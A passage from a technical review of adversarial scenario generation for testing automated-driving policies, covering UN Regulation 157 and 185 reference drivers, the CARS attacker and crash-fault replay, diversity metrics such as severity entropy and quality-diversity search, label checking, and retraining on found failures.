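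The annex offers two driver models as guidance for three situations: a car cuts in, a car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or a car ahead brakes suddenly. In both models, the driver can brake but not steer. In the first, the driver brakes hard after recognising a danger, taking 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds to reach full force. In the second, the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), the driver brakes earlier and in proportion to the danger. Xiao and colleagues use FSM as their main reference driver and describe it as prescribed by the regulation, although the annex offers it only as one of two options.

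### The UN rules in late 2026

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved a broader regulation, Regulation 185, which covers automated driving systems in general. It requires them to drive at least as well as a careful and competent person, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). It can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, because the legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. UN News (2026) had expected the regulation to enter into force in about a month.

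Regulation 185 relies less on fixed tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring of cars on the road, according to session reports in *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. A proposed change to the accompanying guidance, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the careful driver as a general yardstick. Manufacturers would have to explain how they apply it, and could use a reference driver, an approach based on the car's behaviour, or both. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027.

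A replay with FSM is therefore at most one acceptable kind of evidence. A manufacturer could choose a different reference driver, and that choice can change which crashes count.

### A driver who brakes in proportion to the danger

FSM calculates two danger scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score (PFS) is high when the car could not stop in time if the vehicle ahead suddenly braked at 7 m/s². The critical score (CFS) is high when the car is about to hit that vehicle even if it doesn't brake. The reference driver then chooses a braking force b, in m/s²:

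- b = 4 × PFS when CFS is zero;
- b = 4 + 2 × CFS when CFS is above zero.

Comfortable braking is 4 m/s² and maximum braking is 6 m/s². The table applies the formulas to a car driving at a constant 20 m/s behind one driving at 10 m/s.

| Gap | PFS | CFS | Braking chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 0 | 0 | None |
| 50 m | 0.64 | 0 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 1 | 0 | 4 m/s² |
| 18 m | 1 | 0.48 | 5.0 m/s² |
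| 15 m | 1 | 1 | 6 m/s² |

The braking starts 0.75 seconds after the model first detects danger and takes almost half a second to build up to 6 m/s².

For a car in the next lane, FSM first checks whether that car is ahead, slower, moving sideways towards the tested car and likely to reach its path before the tested car has passed. FSM can therefore respond before the other car crosses the line, which changes the result for the 8 m cut-in. If the attacker takes 1.7 seconds to drift across, it was 25 m ahead when it began to move sideways. FSM begins braking 0.75 seconds later, when the gap is 17.5 m, and even at a comfortable 4 m/s² it needs only about 14 m to match the attacker's speed. FSM avoids this crash, although the regulation's own cut-in formula does not require the car to avoid it.

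The same check makes FSM miss other dangers. In the earlier example, where a neighbouring car drifts for three seconds into the tested car's side, the two cars overlap lengthwise, so FSM does not count the other car as ahead. It never brakes and has the same crash. The comparison therefore excuses the tested policy, as the nuPlan rule did, even though gentle braking would have prevented the crash.

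### Choosing the attacker anew

CARS starts from recorded traffic and controls one attacker at a time. A vehicle that looked threatening at the start may turn off or fall behind, so CARS reselects the attacker ten times a second. For every nearby vehicle, it calculates 13 numbers, including distance, relative speed, heading and time to collision. A classifier built from decision trees uses these to estimate the probability that the vehicle is the relevant threat.

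A new vehicle becomes the attacker only after it has ranked highest for five steps in a row (half a second). Without this delay, CARS might switch attackers because of a momentary change in position, before the current attacker had time to influence the tested car. CARS switches attackers in 12% to 16% of runs. On labelled examples, the classifier ranked the intended attacker first 83.0% of the time and among the top three 97.8% of the time.

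### Generating the attacker's motion

A diffusion model, the type of generator used in LD-Scene, produces the attacker's acceleration and turning for the next two seconds. It is trained on recorded driving, and its inputs include the road and the recent movements of nearby vehicles.

At each step of removing noise, an ordinary diffusion model draws from a single bell curve. Suppose half the recorded drivers in some situation braked at 3 m/s² and the other half accelerated at 1 m/s². The best single bell curve centres on gentle braking at 1 m/s², which nobody did. Many small steps reduce this problem, but CARS addresses it directly by combining eight bell curves:

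p(action) = Σ πₖ · N(μₖ, Σₖ),

where πₖ is the weight of curve k, μₖ is its centre and Σₖ is its spread. One curve can then represent braking and another accelerating. Two extra terms in training encourage the model to use all eight curves and to keep their centres apart.

This produces an attacker that drives like the people in the recordings, who rarely hit anyone. Xiao and colleagues then train it with PPO to cause collisions.

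### A reward without fault

Xiao and colleagues write that CARS optimises its attacker for collisions that are the tested car's fault, and they mention shaping the reward against a careful driver. The reward they publish is

R = w₁·(progress) + w₂·(sideways closeness) + w₃·(sideways closing) + collision bonus − time penalty.

Progress is the share of the lengthwise distance that the attacker has closed over a short period, so going from 20 m to 15 m scores 0.25. The two sideways terms reward the attacker for being near the tested car's path and for moving towards it. The supplement's formulas for these three terms don't include FSM or any other fault rule. As published, then, the attacker earns the same bonus for an unavoidable crash as for an avoidable one, and fault is considered only afterwards, when the replay sorts the crashes.

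The results are more credible in one respect because CARS's attacker, unlike Corso and colleagues' RSS attacker, never trained on the rule later used to judge its crashes. A high share of avoidable crashes is therefore a real finding about the crashes it causes.

That share is probably high because the attacker drives gently. Its hardest acceleration or braking in a run averages 2.26 m/s², compared with 6.12 and 6.61 m/s² for two earlier methods in the study. The reward for gradual progress also favours a sustained approach over a sudden one, which gives a careful driver time to respond. STARS relies on the same principle. Xiao and colleagues did not test this explanation for the high share by changing the reward.

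### Replaying the crash

Let C be 1 if a run ends in a collision and 0 if it doesn't. With the attacker's path held fixed, a crash is attributable to the tested policy when

C(tested policy) = 1 and C(reference driver) = 0.

The reference driver, FSM, monitors the run from the beginning and brakes whenever its rules require it. CARS therefore doesn't need to choose how far to rewind, a choice that could determine the verdict in Nishiyama and colleagues' two-second replays. If an attacker runs into the tested car from behind, FSM does not brake, so the same crash happens and the tested policy is not blamed.

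The reference driver must follow the tested car's original path, and its speed at each moment is

v(t) = max(0, v₀(t) − Δv(t)),

where v₀ is the tested car's original speed and Δv is all the braking that the reference driver has added so far. This subtraction causes a problem when the tested car was already braking. If it was slowing at 4 m/s² and the reference driver adds 6 m/s², the replayed car slows at 10 m/s². That is well above FSM's own maximum and about the limit of a good tyre on a dry road. Some crashes may therefore look avoidable only because the replay counts two drivers' braking.

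The error can also go the other way and make the reference driver's braking too weak. If the tested car was wrongly accelerating at 2 m/s², the replay keeps that acceleration, so the reference driver's braking of 6 m/s² slows the car at only 4 m/s². Xiao and colleagues do not report how often either case arises.

The CARS paper argues that the true share of avoidable crashes is at least the measured share of attributable ones, because a better driver might also steer or brake differently. This would be right if every replay stayed within what a car can physically do, but the subtraction in the printed formulas can break that condition, so the minimum is not guaranteed.

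### Attribution with three reference drivers

The main test used nuScenes data from city traffic in Boston and Singapore, and the tested policy was another diffusion model. CARS caused 408 collisions, and FSM avoided 362 of them (88.7%). Xiao and colleagues repeated the check with two other reference drivers. CC-JP, a careful-driver model from the Japanese car industry, avoided 79.7%, and a driver that follows RSS avoided 97.1%.

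All three reference drivers avoided 73.8% of the crashes, and none avoided 2.2%. Whether the remaining 24% count as avoidable depends on which reference driver is used. In the replays, CC-JP's minimum distance to the attacker averages 0.83 m, compared with 3.32 m for FSM, which suggests that CC-JP responds later. The stricter figure, 73.8%, is safer to quote for the tested policy's failures, although all three references use the same replay and so share its double-braking error.

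The attribution rate also depends on which policy is tested. A policy that ignored all other traffic would have many easily avoidable crashes and so a high rate, while one that always drove at least as well as FSM would have a rate near zero. When Xiao and colleagues tested two other policies without retraining the attacker, the rate was 87.8% for a simpler diffusion planner and 86.0% for CTG, which has a different design. All three policies seem to have plenty of room for improvement.

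The main results changed little across seven sets of test runs with different random numbers. All seven sets used the same trained attacker, so they do not show how much the results would change if the attacker were retrained.

### STRIVE and SafeSim rescored

Xiao and colleagues applied the same replay to crashes from three other methods. STRIVE and SafeSim adjust other vehicles' movements using a model of normal traffic, and Bezier-CAT draws a smooth curve to intercept the tested car. The researchers also tested a version of CARS whose attacker uses one bell curve instead of eight.

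The second column below is calculated from the published percentages and counts. The last column gives the share of time steps in which the attacker's acceleration, sideways acceleration or change of acceleration exceeded physical limits.

| Method | Crashes, about | FSM avoids | CC-JP avoids | RSS avoids | Steps beyond limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 411 | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.39% |
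| SafeSim | 29 | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| Bezier-CAT | 573 | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.08% |
| CARS, one curve | 62 | 45.2% | 35.5% | 53.2% | 27.40% |
| CARS | 408 | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

STRIVE and CARS caused about the same number of crashes, but only 30 of STRIVE's were attributable to the tested policy, compared with 362 of CARS's. This is the study's best evidence for replaying crashes with a reference driver, because a tester who counted only collisions would have rated the two methods about equal.

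SafeSim's figure of 44.8% is much less certain because it is based on 13 crashes out of 29. The true rate could plausibly be from 28% to 62%, but even the upper end is well below CARS's rate. Xiao and colleagues do not report how many runs each method had, so readers cannot calculate attack success rates or tell whether SafeSim had fewer runs or succeeded in a smaller share of them.

The comparison may also underrate STRIVE. The original version searches for a way the car could have avoided each crash and discards scenes where it finds none, but Xiao and colleagues do not say whether they kept that step. Even if they did, their replay would not count a maneuver that requires steering, because the reference driver can only brake.

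### Severity entropy

Xiao and colleagues measure diversity by how hard the reference driver had to work. They sort the attributable crashes into three levels:

- easy, when PFS is at most 0.85;
- medium, when PFS is above 0.85 and CFS is below 0.9;
- hard, when CFS is at least 0.9.

Severity entropy is a measure of how evenly the crashes spread over these levels. The published scores match

H = −Σ pᵢ·ln(pᵢ) / ln 3,

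where pᵢ is the share of crashes at level i. If all the crashes are at one level, H is 0. If each level has a third of them, H is 1. CARS had 129 easy, 207 medium and 26 hard crashes, which gives 0.798. STRIVE had no easy ones and scored 0.528, SafeSim scored 0.628 and Bezier-CAT scored 0.260.

The version of CARS with one bell curve had an entropy of 0.797, almost exactly the same as the full system's, although its attribution rate was only 45.2%. Part of the reason is that the entropy covers only attributable crashes, so it does not fall when an attacker adds hundreds of others. It also doesn't reflect the number of attributable crashes, which was 362 for the full system and 28 for the simpler version.

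The match also hides a reversal:

| Attacker | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARS | 35.6% | 57.2% | 7.2% |
| CARS, one curve | 7.1% | 57.1% | 35.7% |

The easy and hard shares have swapped places, but the score is unchanged because the formula treats all three levels alike. An engineer would interpret the two sets very differently, because failing in an easy case suggests that the tested policy missed an obvious danger, whereas failing in a hard case may mean only that it braked slightly late.

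Xiao and colleagues use this comparison to argue that severity entropy is not enough. When they kept only crashes in which the attacker stayed within physical limits throughout, the simpler version had 7 crashes left and its entropy fell to 0.373. The full system had 352 left, with an entropy of 0.796.

Even then, the score measures variety in severity, not in kind. If the tested policy never notices a car cutting in from the left, that one defect could fill all three levels through cut-ins at 50 m, 30 m and 15 m. Xiao and colleagues show six crashes with different geometries, including a cut-in, a drift across the lane line and a side impact, but do not count how often each type occurred.

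### Highways and roundabouts

Without retraining, the same attacker caused about 470 crashes in Chinese highway traffic and about 927 at a German roundabout:

| Traffic | FSM avoids | CC-JP avoids | RSS avoids | Severity entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City streets (nuScenes) | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.798 |
| Chinese highways (AD4CHE) | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% | 0.751 |
| German roundabout (RounD) | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% | 0.759 |

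Braking is a good response to a slower vehicle ahead but often a poor one to a vehicle coming from the side, when the driver may need to steer or even speed up. Xiao and colleagues attribute the lower rate at the roundabout to this. More of the roundabout crashes may also have been unavoidable for any driver, and we cannot distinguish the two explanations using a reference driver that only brakes.

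The roundabout and the city streets are outside the scope of Regulation 157, which excludes roads where traffic crosses the car's path. The highway is the closest of the three settings to what the regulation's driver models were meant for, so 76.4% is a better guide than 88.7% to how CARS performs in the conditions the regulation covers.

CARS replays the attacker's path unchanged, which limits the results in every setting, as it did in Ghodsi and colleagues' searches for an escape. A fixed path is suitable for judging fault, because the reference driver faces exactly the movement that the tested car faced. But the attacker can't react to the reference driver, so if that driver slows a little, an attacker crossing the road may pass in front.

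CARS also leaves out attacks by several vehicles at once, such as the sieges in STARS, and attacks by pedestrians or cyclists. Xiao and colleagues note that pedestrians and cyclists would need their own limits on movement and assumptions about responsibility.

### A reference driver applied to a real crash

A Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, says she got out of a car in a queue and hurried across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

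A Waymo car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit a child, according to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (IBTimes UK, *Waymo Admits One of Their Robotaxi's Hit a Child in California*). The description fits NIEON, Waymo's published reference driver, whose name stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". NIEON is always attentive, which no real driver is, so it sets a higher standard than the average driver.

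Braking about 0.3 seconds earlier than the human is enough to reduce the Waymo car's impact speed from 14 to 6 mph, if both brake at 7 m/s². CARS's fault rule would not count the crash against Waymo, because the reference driver also hits the child. When both hit someone, fault under the rule doesn't depend on whether the car was going faster or slower than the reference driver at impact.

The comparison did not settle the argument. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) called the claim that a computer would do better "not that simple". Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reported that labour leaders had called for Waymo's service to be suspended. The US road safety regulator opened an investigation, and in March the NTSB said it was still examining all aspects of the crash.

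NIEON does not assess how the car was driven before the conflict. It gives the simulated human the automated car's earlier speed and position and changes only the response. If Waymo used it here, the simulated human was also doing 17 mph past a queue of cars at school drop-off time. A careful driver might have been going more slowly, since the crash happened only about 40 feet beyond a stretch with a 15 mph limit. For equally hard braking, the distance needed to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph is proportional to 17² − 6², or 253, while the distance needed to stop from 15 mph is proportional to 15², or 225. A car that braked just as hard from the same point, but from 15 mph, would therefore have stopped before it reached the girl.

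This does not show that driving at 17 mph was careless, since that speed was well under the limit. But Regulation 157 requires automated cars to anticipate danger as well as react to it, and a reference driver that is given the tested car's speed can only test how the car reacts. Testing anticipation would require a model of how fast careful people drive past a line of parked and waiting cars outside a school.

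## Comparing the measures of effectiveness and diversity

Xiao and colleagues score CARS mainly by the share of its crashes that a reference driver avoids. Qiu and colleagues score AED by how often it causes accident types they named in advance. These scores don't show which system is the better tester, because they measure different things on different crashes. It helps to apply several measures to the same crashes.

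Suppose two testers examine the same driving policy and each collects ten crashes. In Set A, all ten are rear-end collisions, and the tested car is at fault in nine. In Set B, the tested car is at fault in four: two rear-end collisions, one collision during a left lane change and one during a right lane change. Attackers caused the other six: two head-on crashes, two crossing crashes at a junction and two crashes with a reversing vehicle.

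| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness (share of crashes that are the car's fault) | 90% | 40% |
| Accident types among all crashes | 1 | 6 |
| Accident types among effective failures | 1 | 3 |
| Effective number of types among effective failures | 1 | 2.8 |

Set A scores higher on effectiveness, and Set B scores higher on every measure of variety. An engineer who watches all the videos wastes one viewing in ten with Set A and six in ten with Set B. However, the engineer learns about three kinds of failure from Set B and only one from Set A.

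The effective number of types, in the last row, allows for some types being much more common than others. If pᵢ is the share of failures that belong to type i, it is

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ·ln pᵢ).

For Set B the shares are ½, ¼ and ¼, the sum is 1.04, and e^1.04 is 2.83. The formula uses the same entropy as the severity score for CARS, but taking the exponential converts it into a number of equally common types. If 98 failures out of 100 were rear-end collisions and the other two were one each of two other types, the plain count would still be 3, but N would be only 1.12. Oddly, if the second tester threw away one of the two rear-end collisions, N would rise from 2.83 to 3, although the set would contain less information.

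### Fault first, then variety

Three of Set B's six types contain only crashes that attackers caused. If Set B's four effective failures had all been rear-end collisions, it would still have had four types to Set A's one, but its whole lead would have come from crashes that attackers caused. A tester can raise the unfiltered count by having attackers ram the car from every side. Testers should therefore apply the fault rule before measuring diversity, as in AED's type score.

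Mistakes by the fault rule can also distort the measured diversity of the failures it keeps. Suppose the rule wrongly blames the tested car for one in ten of the crashes that were not its fault. Set B has six such crashes, all of types missing from its effective failures, so there is a 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% chance that the set gains at least one false type. Set A has only one, a rear-end collision like its effective failures, so wrongly blaming the car for it would leave the number of types at 1.

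### Sample size and the choice of denominator

Type counts grow with the number of crashes. If an attacker's effective failures fall into three types in the proportions ½, ¼ and ¼, a sample of four failures will contain 2.3 types on average, and a sample of nine will contain 2.8. Set A's count of 1 may also be too low. If 10% of the effective failures its attackers cause are of a second type, a sample of nine will include none of that type 39% of the time. N also tends to be too low in small samples.

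To find out which attacker produces more varied failures, a tester should compare equal numbers of effective failures, for example by repeatedly drawing four at random from Set A's nine. To decide which tool to run overnight, it makes more sense to give both the same computing time and accept that the one that finds more effective failures will also find more types.

Effectiveness has a similar problem, because the result depends on what the tester divides by. Suppose Set A took 100 runs averaging 9 seconds, and Set B took 20 runs averaging 90 seconds.

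| Effective failures | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Per crash | 90% | 40% |
| Per run | 9% | 20% |
| Per hour of simulated driving | 36 | 8 |

The share per crash matters most when people have to review the results. The share per run matters when each run takes a lot of work to set up, and the hourly rate when simulator time is scarce.

This choice reverses the ranking of Teach-to-Crash and PAFOT. Teach-to-Crash caused a crash in more of its runs, but PAFOT caused more crashes per simulated hour. Ghazal and colleagues suggest that PAFOT's hourly rate was higher because some of its searches placed an attacker right beside the tested car, which produced bursts of almost instant crashes. PAFOT's lead disappears if we multiply each method's hourly rate by the share of its crashes that were avoidable according to their rough test. Both methods then cause about 50 avoidable crashes per simulated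 hour at 60 mph, while at 48 mph Teach-to-Crash causes about 116 and PAFOT about 61. Simulated hours also exclude the time that the language models take to write the scenarios.

### Different scenes, different movements, different defects

Two crashes can differ in the scene, in how the vehicles moved, or in the defect that caused them. Engineers care most about defects, but scenes and movements are much easier to compare by computer.

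*SimADFuzz* (2024) measures variety by how much of the map the tested car's routes cover. Its routes covered 61.25%, compared with 13.85% for an earlier method, DriveFuzz, and 3.04% for AV-Fuzzer. AV-Fuzzer changes only the other vehicles and never the tested car's route, so it could hardly have scored well, however many defects it found. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) counts failures of a lane-keeping car as unique when they happen on roads with different properties, so a single steering defect could produce many unique failures.

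Measures of movement also have problems. *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (2026) scores how widely scenarios spread in a space of angle-based features, using a measure inspired by Rao's quadratic diversity. In its basic form, Rao's measure is the average distance between two randomly chosen members of a set. This average can be higher for a set with only two extreme kinds of crash than for one that covers the whole range between them. For example, crashes at angles spread evenly from 0° to 90° are 30° apart on average, but if half are at 0° and half at 90°, the average is 45°.

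*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa et al., 2026) counts distinct failures using two measures of how the cars move, and the counts are very different. It trains one attacker on a two-lane highway and discards crashes in which the attacker cut in or braked too close to the tested car, or accelerated into it from behind. The first measure compares the cars' relative positions and speeds over the last eight steps before each crash. Removing near copies leaves about 200 unique failures for each tested policy. The second measure turns each run into a sequence of events, such as "attacker cuts in ahead" or "attacker brakes in the same lane", and groups similar sequences, which sorts the 200 failures into about 12 clusters.

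The two counts can also lead to different conclusions about a method. For one of the two tested policies, Dynasto found about 78% more unique failures than a version that trained the attacker and searched for starting positions at the same time, but only about 20% more clusters.

The distance between two event sequences is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. Because every time step has its own entry, duration can count for more than the kind of event. A cut-in followed by two steps of braking is three edits away from a cut-in followed by five steps of braking. Replacing the cut-in with ordinary driving takes only one edit, although the tested car then faces a different problem.

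Even a perfect description of the movements would not identify the defect. Set A's nine rear-end collisions could come from three defects: the policy brakes late, mistakes stopped cars for moving ones, and accelerates after a cut-in. Set B's four failures could all come from one defect, such as a half-second delay in noticing other vehicles. Set A would then be more diverse for the purpose of repairs.

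*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao et al., 2026) takes the opposite approach, changing the scene while trying to keep the cause of the failure the same. It starts from one known failure and has a language model describe the mechanism, for example that a vehicle partly blocks the route and the tested car does not slow down. The model then proposes new routes, traffic and weather that should preserve this mechanism. The system runs the new scenes, and people check whether the mechanism recurs.

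In one case, the original failure was a collision with a vehicle in the tested car's path. A generator given only the type of failure produced a red-light violation instead, while one given the mechanism reproduced the collision. Over all cases, describing the mechanism raised the share of scenes that strictly preserved it by 6.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.104). With borderline cases included, the gain was 10.6 points (p = 0.011). These gains are small for a method designed to hold the cause constant, so the variety of scenes is an unreliable guide to the number of causes.

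### Quality-diversity search

Corso and colleagues' adaptive stress testing encouraged diversity by adding a distance bonus to an ordinary reward, whereas quality-diversity search builds diversity into how it stores results. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced the best-known version, MAP-Elites, as a general optimisation method. The user chooses a few features and divides their ranges into a grid, and the search looks for the best case for each cell.

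Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, adapted it to testing. The search works as follows:

1. It generates some scenarios at random and runs them in the simulator.
2. It gives each one a score and finds the cell that matches its features.
3. It keeps the scenario if the cell is empty or the new score beats the old one.
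4. It picks a stored scenario at random, changes it slightly, and returns to step 2.

Thousands of copies of one crash can occupy only one cell, so the search gains nothing by repeating it. The search's coverage is the share of cells that contain a scenario, and its QD score is the sum of the scores in all the cells. If each accident type had its own cell and any crash scored 1, Set A would have a QD score of 1 and Set B a score of 6. If only effective failures scored, the QD scores would be 1 and 3.

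*DeepHyperion* (2021) applied this kind of search to a simulated lane-keeping car. *CaDRE* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) used it to create dangerous traffic. In three recorded scenes from nuPlan, they changed the acceleration and steering of one nearby vehicle at a time, within fixed limits. Their grid has 4,000 cells and three features: how much the altered vehicle's steering changed, when the impact came, and from what angle. A collision with the tested car scores 1, and a collision with another vehicle scores 0. A run without a collision scores e^(−d), where d is the closest distance in metres between the altered vehicle and the tested car, so a pass at 2 m scores 0.14.

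The table compares CaDRE with the best result among five other methods, which ran the same number of simulations.

| Scene | Coverage, CaDRE | Coverage, next best | QD score, CaDRE | QD score, next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn across traffic | 56.5% | 27.9% | 1,884 | 553 |
| High-speed lane change | 54.1% | 26.5% | 1,375 | 472 |
| U-turn | 54.2% | 29.0% | 1,699 | 731 |

In each scene, CaDRE filled about twice as many cells as the method with the next-highest coverage. Huang and colleagues report a lead of 158% in the first scene because they compare CaDRE's coverage with that of the method with the next-best QD score, and another method had higher coverage than that one. Some of the empty cells may be impossible to fill. In the first scene, for example, no vehicle starts near the front of the tested car, so an early head-on impact is very hard to produce.

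The result shows that the search explores its grid well, but grid coverage reveals little about defects. Coverage includes runs without a crash. The amount of steering describes the attacker, so the same impact at the same time and angle can occupy as many as ten cells. The measure also has no rule for deciding whether the tested car was at fault. In these experiments, the tested car reacts only to vehicles within 5 m and no more than 45° to either side of straight ahead. In principle, that one blind spot could explain crashes in three-quarters of the grid.

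More recent work on quality-diversity search addresses the choice of features. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) derives features automatically from the situations a policy visits and the actions it takes, because hand-made features limit the search to kinds of variety that somebody thought of beforehand. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) describes robot tests that use a grid over the tested policy's internal representations. Only the highest failure rate in each cell counts toward the score, so similar environments cannot raise it twice. Neither method has a fault rule, so a driving test would have to add one.

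### BehAVExplor and the tested car's own behaviour

In *BehAVExplor*, Cheng, Zhou and Xie (2023) measure variety by what the tested car does, which should be more closely related to its defects than the attacker's steering is. They tested Apollo 6.0, an earlier version of Baidu's driving system, and gave it the true positions of other vehicles to exclude perception errors.

BehAVExplor records the tested car's motion ten times a second and summarises each one-second stretch with statistics such as the average, minimum and variance of the car's speed. A clustering algorithm sorts these stretches into ten groups, so a run becomes a string of group numbers. To get the distance between two runs, BehAVExplor counts the positions at which their strings differ, adds the difference in length, and divides the total by the length of the longer string. The strings 1-1-2-3 and 1-2-2-4-4 differ in two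 positions and by one in length, so their distance is 3/5 = 0.6. Unlike dynamic time warping, this distance treats a slow version of a manoeuvre as different from a fast one.

The search saves every failure. It also saves a harmless run as a starting point for new scenarios if its distance from every earlier run is more than 0.4, or if it came closer to a failure than the scenario it developed from. A second mechanism favours starting points that have led to failures before.

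Failures here include collisions, crossing forbidden lines and not reaching the destination. Cheng and colleagues watched the failures and sorted them into types according to what Apollo did and why. In one type, Apollo treats a slow vehicle as stationary and does not predict its movement. In five 12-hour searches of each of four scenes, BehAVExplor found 16 types, AV-Fuzzer 12, random search 10 and a method called SAMOTA 8. BehAVExplor also found over 60% more failures than AV-Fuzzer, so some of the extra types may be due to the larger sample.

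The better evidence comes from switching off the behaviour distance. These are averages per search:

| Scene | Failures, with distance | Failures, without | Types, with distance | Types, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across a junction | 63.6 | 68.8 | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| Left turn at a junction | 78.0 | 87.8 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| Following a lane | 50.2 | 58.8 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Changing lanes | 61.6 | 66.0 | 5.6 | 3.4 |

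With the distance, the search found more types of failure in every scene despite finding fewer failures, so sample size cannot explain the gain. The number of failures alone would have favored the search without the distance. In the first scene, the number of types also depended on the length of the stretches, with one-second stretches leading to ten types overall and half-second stretches to seven.

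Cheng and colleagues also report a weak negative correlation (−0.22 to −0.28) between behaviour distance and their violation score, and take it as evidence that diversity and failure-finding conflict. But by their definition, a lower score means that a run came closer to a failure, so taken literally, the correlation means that unusual runs were slightly more dangerous. The drop in total failures in the table is better evidence of a conflict.

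Their timings also show that the choice of denominator can change which method ranks higher. SAMOTA found fewer failures than random search in the same 12 hours, but it spent almost half that time on its own calculations. Per hour of running simulations, it found about 3.7 failures and random search 2.8.

BehAVExplor has no rule for deciding who is at fault. One of its 16 failure types is a collision after another vehicle suddenly changes its behaviour, such as by accelerating hard, and some of these collisions may be the other driver's fault. Lu and colleagues later compared DynNPC with BehAVExplor and three other methods. When they counted only violations that the tested car caused, DynNPC found at least 39.71% more distinct patterns than any of the other four methods.

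### The measures side by side

Every one of these measures can rise without a tester finding another defect.

| Measure | What it takes as input | What it rewards | How it can rise without more defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | The outcome of every run | Frequent crashes | Cut in too close for any car to stop |
| Effectiveness | A fault verdict for every crash | Few useless crashes | Repeat one reliable failure, or loosen the fault rule |
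| Number of types | A type for every failure | At least one failure of each type | Run for longer, or divide the types more finely |
| Effective number of types | The share of failures in each type | An even mix | Throw away failures of the commonest type |
| Average distance | Scripts or recorded paths | Failures far apart | Vary details that do not affect the crash |
| Number of clusters | Paths or event sequences, and a rule for similarity | Separate groups | Make the similarity rule stricter |
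| Severity entropy | How hard a reference driver must brake | A mix of easy and hard cases | Repeat one failure at several distances |
| Coverage and QD score | Features, a grid and a score for each case | Filled cells | Choose features that have little to do with the policy |
| Causes sorted by hand | Videos, logs and people's judgment | Different explanations | Describe one cause in two ways |

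A tester can guard against most of these problems by setting the fault rule, the types and the number of runs before the search begins. Publishing the number of effective failures beside any diversity score also helps, because readers otherwise cannot tell whether three types came from four failures or four hundred.

### Checking the labels

Every measure that uses fault or type depends on correct labels, but few studies have checked their labels. In the AdvFuzz study, the automatic filter was probably right about 87% of the collisions that two people reviewed. The reviewers blamed the tested car for 72% of those collisions, so a rule that always blamed the car would have been right 72% of the time.

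People also need an agreed standard before they can judge. The three reference drivers for CARS gave different verdicts on 24% of its crashes, and human reviewers with different ideas of careful driving might also disagree.

*AETHER* (2026) tests fault labels without human judges by running four planners through the same scenes twice, once with other vehicles replaying their recorded paths and once with vehicles that react. If the labels are right, reactive traffic should remove many of the crashes labelled as others' fault and few of those labelled as the tested car's fault. Over 656 pairs of runs, crashes labelled as others' fault fell by 0.28 per run, while those labelled as the tested car's fault rose by 0.04, which was not statistically significant.

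Under replay, 98% of the 200 not-at-fault crashes with vehicles were rear-end collisions. The tested car had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the two seconds before only 6% of them, so the rule rarely excused sharp braking in front of another vehicle. The experiment doesn't show whether the tested car could have avoided the crashes that remained.

Researchers have checked labels for the kind of failure even less. Cao and colleagues reviewed 169 failures by hand, disagreed with the recorded label in 13 cases and were uncertain about 19. Humeniuk and colleagues used about 100 hand-sorted cases to set the threshold for near copies and about 100, in seven groups, to tune their clustering. This ties the clusters to human judgment, but agreement with the tuning cases doesn't show how well the method sorts new ones.

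None of these studies compares diversity measures by the number of separate defects they lead to. To do that, engineers would have to trace every failure in a shared collection to its cause, then draw many smaller sets from it and see which measure best predicts the number of causes in each set. The BehAVExplor experiment comes closest. It shows that searching with one particular distance leads to more causes, as sorted by hand, than searching without one. But it doesn't compare that distance with any other, and the people who sorted the causes had also designed the method.

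## Whether retraining on the found failures makes the car safer

Retraining is a way to check fault labels without a panel of reviewers. If the tested policy was responsible for a failure, correcting that failure should help the car in new scenes without making it worse at ordinary driving. Training on a crash that no driver could have avoided should not improve the policy, and might make it overcautious.

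### How a useless crash could make a car overcautious

Suppose a policy earns 1 point for a trip at normal speed and 0.5 for a trip at a crawl, and loses 10 for a crash. On one training trip in ten, an attacker cuts in 8 m ahead. At normal speed the car can't brake in time, so it loses an average of 1 point per trip to crashes, which cancels everything it earns. A crawling car avoids these crashes and keeps its 0.5, so training favours crawling. If the attacker cuts in 20 m ahead instead, the policy can score higher by driving normally and braking when the other car moves across.

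In real traffic, an 8 m cut-in might happen once in 100,000 trips. Crawling would then give up 0.5 points per trip to save an average of 0.0001. The car becomes overcautious because the attack is inescapable and the training schedule makes it common.

Sometimes even crawling doesn't prevent a crash, as when another vehicle rams the car from behind. Every action then earns the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from the crash. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) warn of both effects in *From Attacks to Curricula*.

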